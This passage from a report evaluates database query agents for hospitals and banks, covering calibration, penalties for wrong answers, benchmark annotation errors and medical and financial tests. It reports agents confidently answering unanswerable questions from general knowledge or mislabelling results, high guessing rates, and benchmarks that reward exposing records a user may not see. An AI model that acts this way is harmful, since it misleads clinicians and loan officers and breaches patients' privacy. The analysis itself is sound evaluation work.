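For GPT-4o, the classifier already reached 71% from the question alone, so it was mostly recognising hard questions. That would help little with the doubled debt in the loan example, where the question was easy and the query ran the first time. Sentinel does count joins that match no declared link in the schema, which might have flagged that query, but the schema checks as a group added little to its predictions.

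### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A system is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% likely to be right are right. Sentinel's raw estimates were badly calibrated. On the adjustment questions, it gave 44% of GPT-4o-mini's delivered answers a score of at least 90%, but only 71% of those were correct. With λ at 9, a hospital that trusted the raw scores would have lost an average of 1.9 points on each of those answers.

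Song and colleagues corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the share of similarly scored answers that were correct, while keeping the scores in the same order. On the test questions, answers with a corrected score of 70–80% were right 78% of the time. The average gap between estimate and outcome fell from about 25 percentage points to between 3 and 7. Even a gap of 3 percentage points is too large at λ = 99, where the threshold is 99%, because answers that are right only 96% of the time would lose an average of 3 points each.

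The correction also depends on the accuracy of the verdicts it uses. EHRSQL's official marking requires an exact match with the result of the reference query, which the benchmark's creators treat as correct. This can reject "90" when the expected result is "90.0", so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers that did not match exactly. When two of the researchers rechecked 100 of its verdicts, they agreed with each other on 93, and GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched theirs on only 69 of those 93. Under exact matching, the accuracy of GPT-4o's delivered answers at λ = 1 drops from 69% to 52%, and its lead over refusing every question shrinks from 0.21 to 0.03. Exact matching is too strict, but a hospital can't enforce a 99% threshold with a judge that is wrong this often about answers that don't match exactly.

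Calibration can also go out of date. Sentinel learns from one agent's transcripts, so a hospital that switches to a new model has to collect new transcripts and repeat the training. A change in the questions people ask could have a similar effect, for example if a department starts asking about things the database doesn't cover.

### Recognising questions that the database cannot answer

Newer models do much better on answerable questions. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) used questions from the 2024 competition to test a tool that connects language models to MIMIC-IV. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 94 of 100 answerable questions correctly, and gpt-oss-20B, a small model that runs on a laptop, answered 93. The paper tested only gpt-oss-20B on unanswerable questions, and the model abstained on 69 of 100.

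The preprint by Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues (2025) sorts the 31 failures by type. In 12, the model ran a valid query but mislabelled the result. For example, when asked for certain patients' invoice numbers, it returned event numbers from the billing table and called them invoice numbers. In another 15, it answered from general medical knowledge, such as by listing the side effects of a sedative. The remaining four included misunderstandings and requests for clarification.

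These failures can outweigh high accuracy on answerable questions. At λ = 9, gpt-oss-20B averages 0.93 − 0.63 = 0.30 on the answerable questions and 0.69 − 2.79 = −2.10 on the unanswerable ones. If a fifth of all questions are unanswerable, as in the competition, its overall score is −0.18, while refusing everything scores 0.20. A general medical answer or a request for clarification arguably does not deserve the full penalty. If those 19 responses score zero and only the 12 mislabelled results count as errors, the overall score rises to 0.16, which is still below the score for refusing everything.

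A hospital could add a checker that reviews each query before the agent runs it. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tested this with 4,200 cases from three intensive-care databases, divided equally among correct queries, incorrect queries, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker. When it classified the question before examining the query, it identified 93.0% of the unanswerable questions but let only 80.4% of the correct queries through unchanged. When it did both in one step, it identified only 70.7% of the unanswerable questions but let 97.9% of the correct queries through unchanged. The two-step design makes more sense where λ is high or users often ask for things that the database lacks.

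Neither design dealt well with ambiguity. In SCARE, none of the seven checking methods recognised more than 39% of the ambiguous questions. Given the one-word question "Sodium?", models approved a query that only looked up the word "sodium" in the list of laboratory tests. In M3, ambiguity accounted for five of the ten questions that at least one model got wrong. One asked how many current patients were aged 60 or above. Claude counted the 44 with no recorded date of death, but the benchmark's answer was one, the number still in hospital.

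Ambiguity also limits the runner-up's method of answering only when several models agree. A question in M3 asked for the number of days since a patient's last stay in the discharge lounge. Both models counted from the end of the stay, while the reference query counted from the start, so requiring the models to agree would not have prevented the mismatch. The Reliability Score has no separate value for asking the user what they meant, although this is often the best response and takes only a few seconds.

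The newest models still vary widely in their tendency to guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in subjects including health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In fall 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its new GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

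These rates matter when a database agent's lookup finds nothing and the model must either report that or answer from memory, as gpt-oss-20B did 15 times. They do not predict how often the agent will be wrong, because it can look things up.

The choice of λ can also reverse a ranking. Artificial Analysis calculates its main score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and giving refusals zero, which is equivalent to λ = 1. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%, so it would rank first if λ were 0. Its main score was 46, below Gemini 4 Carbon's 54, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini's score and low guessing rate imply that it answered about 59% right and 5% wrong. If λ were 9, Gemini would score about 0.18 per question and Claude −1.30.

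### Setting λ for each class of question

A single λ treats all errors alike. If the agent reports a debt of 15,000 as 15,100, probably nothing happens, but if it reports 30,000, the bank refuses the loan. The heart-risk fault in British general practices also mattered mainly where a score crossed the treatment threshold. The direction of an error matters too, because overstating a debt harms the applicant, while understating it may leave the bank with a loan the customer can't repay.

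The usual reply is to set λ separately for each class of question, according to how people will use the answer. A hospital group that also lends to patients might start with values like these:

| Question | What happens to the answer | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many patients received Lopressor last year? | Managers use it for rough planning | 4 | 80% |
| What is this patient's latest potassium level? | A doctor sees it beside a link to the laboratory report | 9 | 90% |
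| What is this customer's total debt? | A fixed limit turns it into a refusal | 99 | 99% |

An error in the potassium level could be dangerous, but its λ is fairly low because the doctor can check the value. If doctors catch nine out of ten wrong values by following the link, the expected harm falls by nine tenths, and a λ of 99 becomes about 10. A hospital should measure how often doctors actually follow the link.

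Separate classes make calibration harder. An agent that is right 95% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time when it looks up one value and 80% of the time when it adds up figures from several tables. Each class therefore needs its own test questions. People also reuse answers for other purposes. A manager may ask for a patient count for planning, and a colleague may later quote it in a decision about treatment. The organisation can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by showing the intended use beside the answer.

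A deeper objection is that λ lets benefits to some people offset harm to others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a faulty query that misses a patient's penicillin allergy. Saving nine doctors a few minutes each does not compensate that patient. A hospital can respond by excluding allergy questions from the agent's work or by always showing the original record, just as it may require a person to approve certain actions however accurate the agent is.

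An organization could also set λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, extremely high. In the strictest version of the Reliability Score, λ equals the number of test questions, so one error outweighs all the correct answers. The winner of the 2024 competition made 8 errors on 1,167 questions and scored −7.12 on that version, and human analysts would probably score below zero too.

### When a person answers instead

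The Reliability Score gives a refused answerable question zero points, as if nothing happened next. In practice, the doctor or loan officer usually asks an analyst, who takes longer and may also be wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the analyst is right and *d* the cost of the delay, measured in correct answers. Passing the question on is then worth *q* − λ(1 − *q*) − *d*, and the agent should answer if

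*p* ≥ *q* − *d* / (1 + λ).

With λ at 9, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 90%. If an analyst is right 99% of the time and the delay subtracts a tenth of the value of a correct answer, the threshold rises to 98%, because the hospital has a better option than the agent. If the analyst is right 90% of the time and the delay subtracts half that value, the threshold falls to 85%.

In the earlier example, the agent scored 700 by withholding 200 answers. Suppose those questions go to an analyst, and the delay subtracts half a point per question. The total rises to 740 if the analyst gets 97% of them right, but falls to 400 if the analyst gets only 80% right, which is below the 500 the agent would score by answering everything.

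An analyst's general accuracy may be misleading here, because the questions an agent withholds tend to be hard. Some are ambiguous, and an analyst who doesn't ask for clarification may misread them too. A hospital can estimate *q* by having two analysts independently answer the same sample of withheld questions, then investigating every disagreement. Both analysts may still make the same mistake, so it helps to check some of the matching answers against the original records.

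When λ is high, the people who do this work must also be very accurate. Suppose a bank sets λ at 99 for total debt and passes doubtful cases to an analyst who is right 98% of the time. Under the bank's scoring, the analyst loses an average of one point per question, even before counting the delay. If the bank believes that one wrong total cancels 99 correct ones, it should have a second person check the analyst's figures as well as the agent's.

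## What scores on general benchmarks can and cannot show

A bank that requires 99% of answers to be right needs evidence that an agent can achieve this accuracy, and the easiest evidence to find is a score on a public benchmark. The best-known benchmarks for translating ordinary-language questions into SQL queries (text-to-SQL) are Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0. The best systems now score above 80% on BIRD and above 90% on a version of Spider 2.0. These scores can help a buyer decide which agents to test, but the benchmarks contain many errors, and an agent's accuracy on one database is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

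### How Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0 work

Each benchmark example consists of a question, a database and a reference query written by a human annotator. The agent sees the question and the schema and writes its own query. A scoring program runs both queries and compares the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the results match. Comparing results is fairer than comparing query text, because SQL allows many ways to write the same request.

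Spider, released in 2018, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *ESQ-Bench* that those databases average only about five tables each, with tidy names and fully documented links.

According to its project website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the 2023 benchmark BIRD has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases, in subjects from hockey to healthcare. The stored values keep their original, often inconsistent formats. BIRD also supplies hints about the data. For example, one hint is that only an account's owner can take out a loan, so the agent knows to filter on the account type. In 2024, an IBM system scored 67.86% with the hints and 57.13% without them. A loan officer won't attach a hint to each question, so a bank's agent has to find that information elsewhere.

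Spider 2.0 tests longer queries on bigger databases. XLANG Lab, which built the benchmark, describes it on the website *Spider 2.0* as 632 tasks drawn from business databases, many with over 1,000 columns. A correct query can exceed 100 lines. The version most relevant to this report is Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions on Snowflake, a commercial cloud database. XLANG Lab has published the expected results for all 547 questions but reference queries for only a small share of them.

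### The latest scores

GPT-4 scored 54.89% on BIRD in July 2023. By June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 had reached 80.04%, GPT-5.5 about 73% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 71%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Gemini-SQL2 led BIRD's track for single trained models, which Google Cloud says separates a model's own ability from that of systems with several components. In late August, *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave the top score on the leaderboard as 82%. That score may belong to a system with several components, so it doesn't necessarily show progress since June.

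A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on BIRD. Zhu and colleagues trained a model, ReViSQL-K2.6, that scored higher by writing 16 queries for each question and choosing one from the largest group that returned the same result. The comparison is only approximate because the model answered a corrected set of BIRD questions, while the human score comes from the original benchmark. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s.

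A system called Native mini had the leading score on Spider 2.0-Snow in May 2026, at 90.31%. XLANG Lab's website still lists a much older result: GPT-4o solved 10.1% of Spider 2.0 tasks, compared with 86.6% on the original Spider. That result explains why researchers wanted a harder benchmark in 2024, but it doesn't show what current agents can do.

Scores on the leaderboard also depend heavily on the agent, the program around the model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 26% in XLANG Lab's own basic agent, 38% in an agent from Chat2DB and 61% in one from Meituan. A hospital reading a model's score therefore needs to know which agent produced it and whether the vendor is selling that agent.

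### Two queries that agree only on the test data

Suppose a benchmark asks how many patients received metoprolol tartrate, and its prescriptions table has three rows:

| Patient | Drug |
|---|---|
| 1 | metoprolol tartrate |
| 2 | metoprolol tartrate |
| 3 | aspirin |

The reference query counts each patient once:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id)
FROM prescriptions
WHERE drug = 'metoprolol tartrate';
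```

The agent leaves out one word:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(patient_id)
FROM prescriptions
WHERE drug = 'metoprolol tartrate';
```

Both queries return 2, so the agent gets full marks. But the agent's query counts prescriptions instead of patients. If patient 1 gets a repeat prescription, the reference query still returns 2 and the agent's returns 3. In a hospital with years of repeat prescriptions, the agent's count could be several times the true number.

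In real benchmarks, a reference query can be wrong without the test data exposing the error. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a BIRD question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted the lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00" because 1 comes before 2. The original data did not expose this mistake, so the researchers added a fictional eleven-minute lap that would make any query with the same fault return the wrong driver.

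*ParSEval*, a tool by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), systematically generates test databases with features such as duplicate rows and missing values, looking for one on which the agent's query and the reference query return different results.

Execution accuracy can also mark a correct query as wrong. In *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for a list of customers, which an agent could reasonably answer with names, ID numbers or both. Most scoring programs accept only one reference query. They also differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results, so two teams can report different scores for the same answers.

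### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

A score is also unreliable if the reference query is wrong or the question is unclear. In January 2026, Jin and Zhu published an audit of 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's public questions, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries.

They first used their own agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, to check each example by running queries and to report any problems. Two researchers then independently reviewed every flagged example, and the full team of four settled disagreements. Finally, the team looked for the same faults in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty examples that a team at the company Arcwise had found earlier.

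The audit found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples (62.8%). It sorted them into four kinds, and some examples had more than one:

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't follow the question's logic | The question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | An event has several budget rows, but the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
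| The domain knowledge is wrong | The hint calculates a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

The age error would make a patient born in December 1960 appear to be 66 in January 2026 instead of 65. A query with this error could put patients on the wrong side of an age limit for treatment.

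These rates include examples whose only fault is an ambiguous question, so they do not measure the share of wrong reference queries. When Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, they changed 48 examples, including the reference query in 41. But the team focused on examples its agent had flagged, so it may have missed some errors.

Jin and Zhu cite an error rate of 49% in BIRD's financial questions. The figure comes from *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024), for which Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues worked with the Swedish bank SEB and checked all 106 questions about a banking database in BIRD's public development set. They found a problem in 52 examples, or 49%. The most common fault in the questions was poor spelling or grammar. Only 22 examples, or 21%, had a wrong reference query, so 49% is more than double the share of wrong answers.

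Some of those 22 errors were serious, though. One reference query matched clients to accounts by district, so it assigned clients the accounts of other people in the same district. An agent that linked each client to the right accounts could have lost a point.

The audit's error rates describe older versions of both benchmarks. Jin and Zhu used the Spider 2.0 reference queries as they stood on August 20, 2025, and note that XLANG Lab updated them on October 29. BIRD (2025) released a revised set of development questions, with corrected hints and queries, on November 6. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a related paper by the same team (Jin, Choi and colleagues), gives a different error rate for Spider 2.0-Snow, 66.1%.

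A system can score 82% on a benchmark even when an audit finds errors in half of its examples, for several reasons. The leaderboard uses hidden test questions, which the audit did not cover. A faulty reference query can still return the right result, and an agent can guess the annotator's reading of an ambiguous question. Agents may also repeat the annotators' mistakes, because training on faulty examples rewards copying them. Zhu and colleagues checked about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training data and found wrong reference queries in 52.1% of them.

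### What correction did to scores and ranks

Jin and Zhu ran 16 agents from the BIRD leaderboard on their sample of 100 questions, before and after correction. Twelve agents' scores rose and four fell. These agents showed some of the largest changes:

| Agent | Rank before | Rank after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | 62% → 81% |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) | Rose to 81% |
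| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | Rose |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | Rose slightly |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 | Fell |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | Fell |

CHESS answered 12 questions correctly but was at first marked wrong because of errors in the reference queries. In five of those queries, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the keyword that the agent also left out in the metoprolol example. SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56% to 52%, had made the same mistake as the annotators on two questions and lost credit for them once the reference queries were corrected.

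A Google study, *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026), also found that flawed reference answers caused more than two thirds of the apparent failures it examined on Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark. A published score may therefore understate what an agent can do.

The new ranking is also inconclusive. In a sample of 100 questions, an agent with a true accuracy of 70% could easily score 65% or 75% by chance. The old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but an estimate from 16 agents is very uncertain.

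Jin and Zhu also rewrote 19 questions and 17 hints, which made the questions clearer. When they corrected only the reference queries, the ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected set, so clearer wording seems to account for part of the change in ranking. Doctors and loan officers often ask vague questions, so the agent that does best on carefully worded questions may not be the best for them.

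### Larger schemas

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark score would not show how well an agent handles a different database. Mishra and colleagues built ESQ-Bench to study this. It has 550 questions about six invented databases of increasing complexity, all on Oracle, a database system that many financial companies use. The most complex databases have abbreviated column names, missing links between tables and several overlapping tables for the same concept, such as customer, client and party.

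In the table below, the first figure in each cell counts a query that fails to run as wrong. The second, in brackets, leaves those queries out, as the paper's headline scores do.

| Databases | Tables in each | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales orders, university records | 10 | 78.9% (79.8%) | 87.4% (87.4%) |
| Portfolio management, healthcare | 48–52 | 51.3% (60.3%) | 65.4% (74.9%) |
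| Core banking, insurance | 168–177 | 50.7% (57.2%) | 55.1% (68.7%) |

Counting only the queries that run can reverse a comparison. Among queries that ran on the banking and insurance databases, GPT-4o scored 57.2% with information about the schema and 77.8% without it. But without that information, barely half of its queries ran. Over all the questions, it scored 50.7% with the information and 40.1% without it.

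The number of tables doesn't explain the whole decline, because the types of question change too. GPT-4o answered none of the questions about organisational hierarchies correctly on the middle pair of databases, but 87% of such questions on the largest pair, because the prompt there specified which Oracle command to use. The databases are also synthetic, so although the results suggest that accuracy can fall sharply on a complicated schema, they don't show how far it would fall at a particular bank.

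### Does "silent divergence" count errors?

ESQ-Bench also has a measure called silent divergence, meant to catch queries that match the expected result but could go wrong on other data. It flagged 92% of GPT-4o's matching queries on the simplest databases and 99% on the most complex. If those flags were all correct, nearly every apparently correct answer would be a hidden error.

The automated version of the measure flags a query if it returns the right result but its text differs from the reference query. It would flag a second competent analyst's queries on most questions just because they were written differently. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate of flagged queries mainly reflects such differences.

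They also define a stricter version with two tests. The first flags a query whose result matches the reference's if a "distractor", a plausible but wrong query, also returns that result. This detects weak test data rather than a wrong query, because the agent's result can match both only if the reference and the distractor return the same result. The test would then flag every correct query for that question, including the reference itself.

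The second test is sound. Much like ParSEval, it reruns the query on a database containing data likely to expose a mistake. The team is still preparing that data for the harder questions. The team designed four questions to expose problems with missing values, but a formal check on the existing data confirmed no divergences for them.

One pair of those questions shows how small such a difference can be. A query can total a column with `SUM(total_amount)` or with `SUM(NVL(total_amount, 0))`, which first replaces missing amounts with zero. SQL ignores missing values when summing a column, so the two totals are the same unless every amount is missing. In that case, the first query returns no value and the second returns zero. The right result depends on the purpose. For a loan decision, zero would be more dangerous, because a customer with no recorded balances would appear to have no debt.

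### Other database systems

Spider and BIRD mainly use SQLite, a small database system that stores its data in a single file. Hospitals and banks usually run larger systems, each with its own dialect of SQL. *PolySQL* (2026), by Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues, measured the effect of switching between systems. The researchers copied the databases behind 300 benchmark questions into five other systems and tested 16 models on all six. They compared the result of each model's query with the result of the original reference query in SQLite, so they did not have to translate the reference queries.

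The paper reports an average drop in accuracy of 10.1% outside SQLite. Its scores for individual models suggest a slightly larger average drop, from about 49% to 36%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, fell from 63% on SQLite to 50% on PostgreSQL and 45% on Snowflake. These models are now old, so the size of the drop may be different for current ones.

Some dialect errors are easy to detect. In *Dial*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a system that ended an Oracle query with `LIMIT 10`, which Oracle rejects with an error message. But Perlitz and colleagues attribute only 8% of the new failures to syntax and 61% to faulty logic, such as wrong filters or joins. The logic group also includes data-type mistakes, some of which cause error messages, so not all of these failures are silent.

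A model's failures on SQLite also poorly predicted which questions it would fail on other database systems. A hospital that runs PostgreSQL therefore can't rely on a published list of an agent's SQLite mistakes to decide which kinds of question to avoid.

### What a buyer can conclude from a score

A benchmark score is a reasonable basis for a shortlist if the list is long enough. In Jin and Zhu's sample, a bank that shortlisted the top three agents from the original ranking would have missed both agents that tied for first after correction. A shortlist of the top seven would have included both.

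Scores are more useful for ruling out weak systems than for choosing between systems with similar results. Llama 3.2, a small model that can run on an ordinary computer, answered 13.3% of ESQ-Bench's questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 64.9%. Errors in the reference queries could hardly explain a gap that wide. A buyer has less reason to reject an agent that is only a few points behind, since MAC-SQL rose nine places after correction.

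Scores can track progress over time if the test stays the same. The rise on BIRD from 55% in 2023 to 82% in 2026 is too large to be an artefact, but smaller changes may be. When BIRD's team cleaned up its development questions in September 2023, ChatGPT's score rose from 37% to 42% although the model had not changed. Some of the data in Spider 2.0 can also change. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* recommends testing on fixed snapshots and recording the versions of the data and the database system.

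The best argument for public benchmarks is that outsiders can check them. Researchers found the errors in BIRD because its questions and reference queries are public, whereas a buyer can't audit a vendor's private test. Benchmarks also let a buyer compare dozens of agents at almost no cost. Checking a benchmark is fairly cheap too. Jin and Zhu's error-checking agent cost $0.44 per BIRD example, or about $220 for all 498, plus the researchers' time. A hospital that writes its own test should expect to make similar mistakes, because BIRD's errors got through even though two people annotated each question independently and an expert reviewed the result.

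A high score on a benchmark doesn't show how often an agent will be wrong on another database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 87% of the questions correctly on ESQ-Bench's simplest databases and 55% on its most complex. A benchmark with many wrong reference queries also can't distinguish an agent that is right 97% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, and a bank with λ at 99 would accept only the second.

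Execution accuracy also does not distinguish refusals from wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer (λ = 9), an agent that scores 80% would average 0.8 points per question if it declined the other 20%, but −1.0 if it answered them all wrongly.

A score on BIRD or Spider 2.0 is not evidence that an agent respects permissions. Both benchmarks give the agent a whole database and reward it for finding the answer, so it would earn a point even for showing a nurse a neighbour's test results that the nurse isn't allowed to see. Some newer benchmarks add access rules.

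A leaderboard that tests each question once also can't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that scores 80% might always get the same 80% of questions right, or it might have an 80% chance on every question. In the second case, it would answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This difference matters in practice. ReViSQL-K2.6 beat the human score only by choosing among 16 attempts, but two doctors who ask the same question would each normally see one attempt and could get different answers.

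A score for answering questions is not evidence that an agent can safely change data. BIRD Mini-Dev contains only queries that read data, so an agent could answer all of them correctly without having to decide whether to overwrite a dose, or what to do if an update changes 400 rows when the user expected one.

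## Testing the agent on medical and financial data

In tests on medical and financial data, the accuracy of database agents has ranged from below 20% to above 80%, depending heavily on how readable the database is, how many patients or companies a question covers and how much the agent knows about the columns. These studies can help a hospital or bank decide what to test, but it still has to test the agent on its own data. To show that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, the agent must answer about 300 suitable questions without an error. Agents that write orders, rather than only answering questions, need other tests as well.

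### Company accounts stored as code numbers

The most detailed financial test comes from Kensho, whose databases store terms such as "annual" and "revenue" as code numbers. Sehanobish and colleagues drew 359 questions from six months of logged queries, 221 about company accounts and 138 about deals such as takeovers. Database experts wrote a reference query for each question. The question "Nvidia revenue from 2020 to 2025" is short, but its reference query joins seven tables, and writing it requires knowing that total revenue is item 28 and annual figures are period type 1.

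As mentioned earlier, none of the seven existing systems answered half of the questions correctly, although nearly all their queries ran. They used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Kensho's own system, FLINT, used the same model and did better:

| System | Company accounts | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| Chase-SQL | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| CHESS, choosing among ten attempts | 35.6% | 49.6% |
| FlexSQL | 43.4% | 40.6% |
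| ReFoRCE | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| FLINT | 68.8% | 65.2% |

CHESS tied for first place on Jin and Zhu's corrected BIRD questions, with 81%. On company accounts, at least 64% of the failures the researchers analysed for each existing system involved a wrong code number. For example, a query with the wrong period code runs normally but returns quarterly revenue to someone who asked for the annual figure.

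FLINT looks up the code numbers in the database before it writes the query. It also retrieves similar examples from a small collection that experts wrote (27 for accounts and 18 for deals). Its instructions explain conventions that aren't clear from the column names, for example that "revenue" means annual revenue unless the user says otherwise. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on accounts and 32 on deals without the lookup step, and by 11 and 25 points without the examples. Experts need one to three weeks to prepare FLINT for a new database.

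The comparison may favour FLINT, because its developers also built the test and had to adapt the other systems to it. For example, they left out the component Chase-SQL normally uses to search for stored values. But they also gave three of the other systems some of FLINT's components, so FLINT's lead probably reflects a real advantage.

Even FLINT got about a third of the questions wrong under strict marking. Many of those answers had the right values and differed only in an unimportant column. Accepting them raises its accuracy to about 85% on accounts and 76% on deals, which is still far too low for a bank that requires 99%. On company accounts, FLINT did worse on the simplest questions (14 of 22 correct, or 64%) than on moderately complex ones (75%), partly because it added unnecessary steps such as currency conversions.

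### One patient or a whole hospital

Tests on medical data range from a single small table to an entire hospital database. In *Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application for database analyses*, Far, Sun and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to one table about 2,420 liver-cancer patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Team members who knew the data wrote 30 questions, and a data scientist prepared the reference answers. When given a description of every column, the chatbot answered 19 questions correctly (63%). A version that instead searched for relevant columns answered 16 correctly (53%).

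Thirty questions are too few to show which version is better. The 95% confidence intervals are 45% to 80% for the first and 34% to 72% for the second. The errors are more informative. Choosing the wrong column was one of the most common faults in both versions. When someone asked about patients listed for a transplant, the second version used a liver-disease severity score from the time of the transplant instead of the earlier one. The value was real but from the wrong time, like the haemoglobin reading from an old admission.

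*Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Mount Sinai in New York, tested whether nine models could count records by reading them. Each model was given tables of emergency visits, with 5 to 25 rows, and asked how many rows met certain conditions. When there were several conditions, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time answering directly and 77% reasoning step by step. Even with reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest.

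GPT-4o was almost always right when it wrote Python code to do the counting. That part of the study used only 50 tables per model and did not involve SQL, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the result suggests that accuracy, as well as privacy, is a reason to do the counting in the database.

The largest test is *EHR-Complex*, by Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026). It has 3,915 test questions about the full MIMIC-IV database, which covers 365,000 patients in 31 tables. Agents could run up to 50 steps of SQL or Python per question. GPT-5.4 scored highest overall, at 65%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 63%. GPT-5.4 scored about 85% on questions about one patient but 45% on questions about groups of patients.

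Small misreadings cause many of the errors on questions about groups. One question asked how many patients had a certain bowel diagnosis and a kidney test during their first hospital stay, and then any microbiology test during their second. The agent treated each patient's first stay with that diagnosis and test as the first stay, even if the patient had earlier ones. It reported 771 patients, which would not have looked suspicious, but the correct number was 250.

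Some of the reference answers are debatable. In another case the agent counted 33 patients instead of 15. It wrongly included other asthma codes. It also accepted any drug whose name contained "acetaminophen", while the reference query required that exact name. A doctor who wants to know who received acetaminophen might prefer the agent's broader match. Language models helped write the reference queries, so the scores may somewhat understate what the agents can do.

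### What documentation adds

A hospital can improve an agent's accuracy by describing its data better, without changing the model. In *DataAtlas*, Giancotti, Fani and colleagues (2026) used language models to write data dictionaries, which explain each column and give sample values. On 25 questions about intensive-care patients with suspected pneumonia, accuracy rose from 52% with the schema alone to 88% with one of these dictionaries.

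The researchers also found errors in the official documentation, which described a COVID status column as true or false when it contained 1.0 and 0.0. The generated dictionaries had errors too, such as confusing hospital admission with intensive care admission, so an expert has to check them before an agent relies on them.

Documentation alone may not be enough, but it can determine whether an agent's queries run at all. In *Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms*, Ye, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems to write SQL that finds patients with type 2 diabetes. On real records from the University of North Carolina's health system, none of the queries ran when the systems had little information about the database, but all of them ran once the systems had a detailed codebook.

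Those queries found over 90% of the patients who met the reference definition, but they also selected many who did not. The researchers measured both kinds of error with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The systems scored between 0.57 and 0.68, which implies that roughly half of the patients they selected didn't meet the definition. A basic search by diagnosis code scored 0.54. The system that did best on synthetic records scored 0.99 on them but 0.64 on real ones, so a vendor's demonstration on synthetic records is weak evidence of how well a system will work in a hospital.

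### Why the results differ so widely

Newer models are better, but the age of the model explains only part of the variation. Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *LuthorSQL*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 227 new questions about eight databases that became public after the model's training. These were not specifically medical or financial, and the model answered 97% correctly. The table compares that result with others from this section:

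| Data | Model | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table of liver-cancer patients | GPT-4o (2024) | 30 | 53–63% |
| Kensho's company accounts, best existing system | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 221 | 47% |
| Kensho's company accounts, FLINT | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 221 | 69% |
| MIMIC-IV, one patient | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 1,760 | 85% |
| MIMIC-IV, groups of patients | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 2,155 | 45% |
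| Eight newly published databases | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 227 | 97% |

The best existing system on Kensho's data used a newer model than the liver-cancer chatbot but scored lower, because it had to work with code numbers spread over many tables. GPT-5.4 did almost twice as well on single patients as on groups of patients in the same database. FLINT's score on company accounts was 69% or 85%, depending on how strictly the researchers treated extra and missing columns.

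The 97% score shows how accurate a current agent can be on a readable database, but a bank can't use it to predict how Opus 5.5 would do on tables like Kensho's. The same model scored 77% on 796 questions from BIRD's training data. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that their new questions were easier than BIRD's, and that language models checked the questions while people reviewed only a sample.

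### Choosing the test questions

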